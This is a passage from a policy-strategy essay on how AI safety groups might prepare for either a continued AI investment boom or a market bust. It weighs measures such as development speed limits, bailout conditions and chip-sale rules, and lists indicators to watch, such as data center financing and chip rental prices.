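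These measures would remain more useful after a loss of funding than after a lasting stall in the technology. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their proposals would be redundant if progress stopped and transformative AI were clearly not coming. Testing and security would still help prevent the misuse of existing models, but governments would need less of both.

### Measures that pay mainly in a boom or a bust

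Limits on the speed of development are most useful in a boom. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly a developer improves its models or increases the resources used to build them. A developer that had run out of money might already be below any such limit. Industry agreements to slow down, and compulsory approval before each release, would also have the most effect while developers were expanding. Repealing these measures in a bust would be a mistake, because they would matter again when funding returned.

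Several measures pay mainly in a bust:

- safety conditions for bailouts;
- rules for selling a bankrupt company's chips;
- money and permission for public laboratories to bid for data centers;
- jobs for safety researchers whom developers dismiss;
- cash reserves for safety organizations, since much of their funding depends on the fortunes of AI companies.

Most of these have to be ready before the bust. A laboratory cannot get money from Congress during a three-week bankruptcy sale, and nobody can save a cash reserve after the donations stop. The score of 8 for waiting therefore assumes the coalition does its drafting in advance. If the coalition did nothing until the crash and waiting scored only 5 in a sectoral bust, the average score for waiting would be 2.5.

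### Plans people have proposed

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked how people's plans would change if AI investment fell sharply, the public turned against AI and politicians lost interest in hearing from AI executives. The participant suggested using the lull to pass controls on large models, agree on international treaties and require independent safety audits before a model's release. Another participant expected laws specific to artificial general intelligence to become harder to pass, because fewer people would believe it was possible. That participant wanted safety groups to join artists, environmentalists and workers in seeking limits on computing, rules on the use of data, and product liability.

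Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that AI safety groups were poorly placed to take advantage of a crash, because their leading people had taken positions inside institutions, assuming that models would keep improving quickly. He wanted donors to fund a separate protest movement. Seth Herd replied that Remmelt had not said what anyone should do. Another commenter, Knight Lee, doubted that a crash would change policymakers' minds. He expected richer companies to buy failed developers, people to keep using AI, and only investors to be outraged. Lee's forecast is plausible for a mild bust confined to one sector, but much less so for a crash that put millions of people out of work.

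In the discussion under *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt worried that the researchers remaining after a crash, no longer under pressure to release products, would use cheap surplus computing to invent more efficient kinds of AI. A campaign for new laws could overlook this danger. A bust could therefore be a good time to fund people who watch for new methods, even if the leading products had stopped improving.

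Few people seem to have made plans for an AI bust. In *How are you preparing for the possibility of an AI bust*, an older LessWrong discussion, most of the handful of replies mentioned little beyond ordinary saving and career choices, and one person said a bust would not happen. *What happens if we have another AI winter* asks whether the AI safety community is ready for a slowdown by 2030. It notes that a funding shortage would not change OpenAI's and DeepMind's goal of building artificial general intelligence.

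The strategy papers of 2026 mostly plan for different speeds of progress, with a bust as one possible cause of delay. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, thinks AI powerful enough to transform the world is as likely to arrive before 2038 as after it, and gives an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He writes that a burst bubble may have removed some of today's leading companies by 2035. He therefore recommends relying less on plans that fit only today's companies and governments, and doing more slow work such as training students and founding research fields. He estimates that a project needing five years to produce results has only a one in five chance of being too late.

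Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes a brief AI winter, a period of low funding and slow progress, as a possible part of its 2035 scenario. The paper suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can do useful work immediately should focus on AI arriving soon, while donors should give more weight to later dates because large sums take time to spend well.

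### The case against hedging

Few people can draft a frontier AI bill or test a frontier model. Working on bankruptcy rules leaves them less time for the bills already in Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027.

Work to prepare for a later bust is also wasted if dangerous AI systems arrive first. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier developers expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years, before many government preparations would be ready. A commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years. The commenter argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early.

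This objection can change the result of the worked example. Suppose success in a boom matters twice as much as in the table, because dangerous systems are more likely to arrive while developers have plenty of money. Doubling the boom scores raises the average for pushing now to 7.1, compared with 6.6 for preparing for both. Pushing now scores higher whenever success in a boom matters more than one and a half times as much as in the table.

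Forethought gives a reason to doubt that early scenarios deserve so much extra weight. It roughly estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, partly because society would have more time to prepare. So reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would be worth more in the later scenario. Dangerous AI could also arrive during a bust, since developers would still have their chips.

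The case against hedging is convincing for large projects that would help only in a bust, such as building a mass movement around a crash that may not come, but it is weak for projects that take little work. A few lawyers could probably turn part of an existing safety bill into a short amendment, or draft a rule on chip sales, in several weeks. It would be sensible to put most effort into the current bills and measures that help in every future, and a small share into preparing documents for a bust.

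### Signs that should shift effort

If the coalition could know the future before choosing a plan, it would average 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, compared with 4.6 for preparing for both boom and bust. No sign predicts the future perfectly, but the difference of 1.8 is large enough to justify some effort to get better information.

| Sign | Suggests the boom will continue | Suggests a bust | How it can mislead |
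|---|---|---|---|
| New data center financing | Lenders fund new sites on easy terms | Bond sales fail and builders cancel sites | Construction continues for months under old contracts |
| Chip rental prices | Prices hold up for old and new chips | Prices fall for both, and servers stand idle | New chips can make old ones cheaper during a boom |
| Hiring by frontier developers | They recruit more researchers | They freeze hiring or dismiss researchers | AI may be replacing staff |
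| Large training runs | Developers start more and larger runs | They postpone or shrink runs | Better algorithms need less computing |
| Capability trends | Several developers' models keep improving on difficult tests | Progress stalls at all of them | The best models may be unreleased, or the tests too easy |

Planners should look at several months of data. In the week to November 28, 2026, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 4.7 percent while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes, so anyone watching only one chip would have misjudged the other. To tell a bust confined to AI from an economy-wide crash, planners would also have to watch unemployment and lending to companies outside AI.

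Suppose canceled data center deals are twice as likely if a bust is coming as if the boom will continue. Seeing them would lower the chance of continued boom from 50 to 33 percent, and preparing for both would still do best on average. A second, independent sign of the same strength would lower the chance to 20 percent, and the coalition should then concentrate on the crash. An equally strong sign of continued boom would raise the chance from 50 to 67 percent, enough to favor pushing now. But the signs are rarely independent, because one frightened group of lenders can cause canceled deals, idle servers and layoffs at once.

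Safety groups need to track AI capabilities separately from investment, because capabilities also indicate how urgent the danger is. If financing dried up while models kept improving, safety groups would have to use the crash to get laws passed quickly. If models also stopped improving, the groups could move people to slower work, such as basic research and training.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to any one sign, since AI has passed many milestones without a dramatic change in policy. A coalition could instead review all the signs every three months and decide in advance who has the authority to move staff and money.
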